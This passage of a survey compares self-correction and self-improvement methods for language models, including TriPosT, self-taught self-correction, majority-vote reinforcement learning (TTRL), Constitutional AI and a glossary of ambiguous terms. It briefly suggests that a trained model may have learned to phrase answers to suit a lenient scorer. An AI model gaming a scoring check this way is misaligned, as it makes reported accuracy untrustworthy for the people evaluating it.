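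In TriPosT, LLaMA-7B makes the first attempt. A larger model or a script identifies the first error, and a larger model rewrites the solution from that step. TriPosT discards attempts that never reach the right answer and trains LLaMA-7B on the rest, mixed with solutions that were right from the start. Without enough of these initially correct solutions, the model tries to correct answers that are already right.

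The researchers trained the model on easier questions and tested it on both easier and harder ones. Over the whole test, accuracy rose most on questions about dates, from 29.9% to 37.0%. On the easier arithmetic problems alone, it rose from 39.8% to 52.5%. Successful revisions accounted for only 1.4 points of that gain, so most of it came from better first attempts.

*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) adapts STaR to self-correction. In each round, the model answers a question and then writes corrections. A program compares the first answer and the corrections with a reference answer, and keeps the corrections that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers fine-tune the model on those corrections and repeat the process. A more lenient version also keeps corrections where the answer was already right and stayed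 right.

Phi3-mini originally answered 29.4% of the test questions correctly. In the best setting, its accuracy peaked at 39.2% on first answers and 39.4% after correction. For the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, first answers peaked at 30.0% and corrected answers at 24.8%. These are the best scores from several rounds, so they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, and the peaks may come from different rounds. Even so, the models gained little or nothing from revising.

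Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that learning to correct answers improves a model's knowledge or reasoning. The model may also have learned to phrase its answers to suit the scoring, which only checked whether they contained the reference answer.

| Method | Who writes the corrections used in training? | What selects or scores them? | Feedback when revising in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | The model | Answer key | None |
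| RISE | A stronger model or the model itself | Answer key | None, except in tests with an oracle |
| TriPosT | A stronger model | Correct answers and other rules | The model's own |
| Self-Taught Self-Correction | The model | Reference answers | None |

All four methods change the model's weights and use correct answers during training, even the methods that describe their data as self-generated. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from SCoRe and a related method that reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on examples, makes self-correction usable. SCoRe's comparisons support this, but RISE is a partial exception because it uses weighted fine-tuning and worked well with a stronger teacher.

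"Self-correction" can also refer to a revision inside a single response. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) defines it this way and puts a special marker between the first answer and the corrected one. Models rarely learn this from ordinary reinforcement learning, because few of their responses go from a wrong answer to a right one. A reader can tell the two meanings apart by checking whether a new prompt comes between the answers.

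### Majority votes that change the weights

*Semantic Voting* (2025) describes how voting was used first to choose an answer, then to choose training data, and later as a reward for reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it as a reward on the test questions themselves, without showing the model the correct answers, and called this test-time reinforcement learning.

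A response earns the reward if it matches the majority answer. He and colleagues show that Self-Rewarded Training, by Shafayat and colleagues, uses the same rule. The main difference is that here the training questions are also the test questions. The model writes 64 responses to each question for the vote. Training on 32 of them updates the model's weights, and the process repeats. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy with a single answer rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The paper's abstract reports this as a gain of about 211% relative to the low starting score. On GPQA Diamond, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

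The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's votes. Zuo and colleagues explain that the vote improves during training, so later rewards are better than the first ones. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on others, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

The paper also explains how the method can work when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose three of eight solutions to the restaurant bill give the same wrong total, $96, and the other five each give a different wrong total. The vote picks $96, so the three matching solutions wrongly earn a reward. The other five correctly earn nothing, so five of the eight rewards are right.

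This explanation is incomplete because every positive reward in the example still goes to a wrong answer, so a high share of correct rewards doesn't show that training helps on that question. Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors from different questions mostly cancel out better explains why the model improves overall.

Improvement also depends on the model's starting ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

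A method described as "test-time" may or may not change the model's weights. Zuo and colleagues use "test-time scaling" for any extra computation during testing and divide it into test-time inference, such as voting, and test-time training, which updates the weights. How long an update lasts also varies. Chen and colleagues describe methods that train for a single query, and others with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into long-term weights. Zuo and colleagues trained on a whole benchmark before measuring the result, and their method does not require discarding the new weights afterwards.

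### Revised answers as training data: Constitutional AI

Revision and training can also be successive steps of one method. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used both in *Constitutional AI* to make an AI assistant less harmful. They started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

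The researchers then prompt the model to say how its response is harmful and to rewrite it, and the new version advises against the break-in. They can repeat this several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list called the "constitution". So far this is self-refinement, because only the response has changed. Next, they fine-tune a model on the final versions, without the criticism, which teaches it to give the safer response on the first attempt.

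In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices and human judgements of helpfulness are the training data for a "preference model" that supplies the rewards.

Bai and colleagues describe this as "self-improvement" without human labels for harmful outputs. That is accurate, but people still wrote the principles (about ten) and the worked examples, and supplied many of the prompts and all the helpfulness labels. The model that learns from the revisions may also differ from the one that wrote them. The abstract says the researchers fine-tune the original model, but the detailed description says they fine-tune a pre-trained one, whereas the helpful assistant that wrote the revisions had already had further training.

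Human evaluators preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. This may be partly because the researchers told these evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the earlier assistants had learned from people who rewarded evasive answers.

### Two titles that seem to contradict each other

The titles *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* appear to disagree. The first authors are Jiaxin Huang and Jie Huang, which adds to the confusion. The five questions show that the papers test different processes:

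| Question | "Can Self-Improve" | "Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The weights | One answer |
| How long does the change last? | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | For that answer only |
| Where does the feedback come from? | A vote over 32 solutions to each question | The model's review of its own answer |
| Which parts does the model supply? | The solutions and the pseudo-labels | The answer, the review and the revision |
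| Who checks the result? | Researchers with an answer key, after training | Researchers with an answer key, after revision |

The different results are more likely due to the number of attempts than to external feedback, which neither main experiment gives the model. A vote combines evidence from 32 solutions, while a review depends on one solution and the model's ability to judge it. The second paper also found that voting works, and used it as the baseline that debate failed to beat. Both titles could be true of the same model, which might improve by training on its majority answers and still do worse when asked to review a single answer.

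Readers also tend to drop two qualifications from the second title. "Reasoning" excludes tasks such as making a response more polite. "Yet" allows for later progress, such as SCoRe, which trained a model to revise mathematics solutions successfully without feedback during use, and the newer models that correct satisfiability problems with prompting alone. Jie Huang and colleagues state that "self-correction" in their paper means the intrinsic kind unless they say otherwise. A sentence like that near the beginning of a paper is often the quickest way to find out what a term means.

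### Terms with more than one meaning

| Term | Usual meaning | Common second meaning | Clue in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Training a model on data it helped to produce | Revising an answer during use, as in RISE and TriPosT | Whether the results compare two models or two answers from one model |
| Self-training | Training on answers chosen by the model's confidence or a vote | Training on the model's solutions that match an answer key, as in STaR | Where the labels come from |
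| Self-consistency | Choosing the most frequent of several answers | Agreement across related questions or different wordings | Whether the software repeats one question or varies it |
| Self-correction | Revising a finished answer to remove errors | Fixing an error within a single response | Whether a new prompt asks for the revision |
| Intrinsic self-correction | Correction without external feedback | Correction after an instruction that states only a general goal | Whether the definition concerns who wrote the feedback or how specific it is |
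| Self-refinement | Making an answer better in any respect | Removing errors | Whether the score measures quality or correctness |
| Self-reflection | A written review of an earlier answer | A lesson saved for the next attempt, or a recheck during reasoning | When the model writes the text, and whether the software stores it |
| Self-rewarding | Training on the model's own judgements of its responses | Training on rewards from a majority vote | Whether the model judges the responses or a program counts answers |
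| Self-distillation | Learning from the same model with extra information | Fine-tuning on the best of the model's own samples, as in RISE | Whether the teacher sees something the student does not |
| Test-time training | Updating the weights for one query or session | Training on a whole set of test questions, as in *TTRL* | Whether and when the software resets the weights |
| Self-evolution | An agent's changes to its prompts, memory or tools during use | Reinforcement learning before release, as in *DeepSeek-R1* | Whether the scaffold or the weights change |
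| Generation-verification gap | The gain from selecting among a model's own answers | The difference between accuracy at judging and at answering | Whether the model judges its own samples or answers from elsewhere |
| Recursive self-improvement | An improved AI system helps produce the next improvement | An AI system designs its successor with no human help | Which research decisions people still make |
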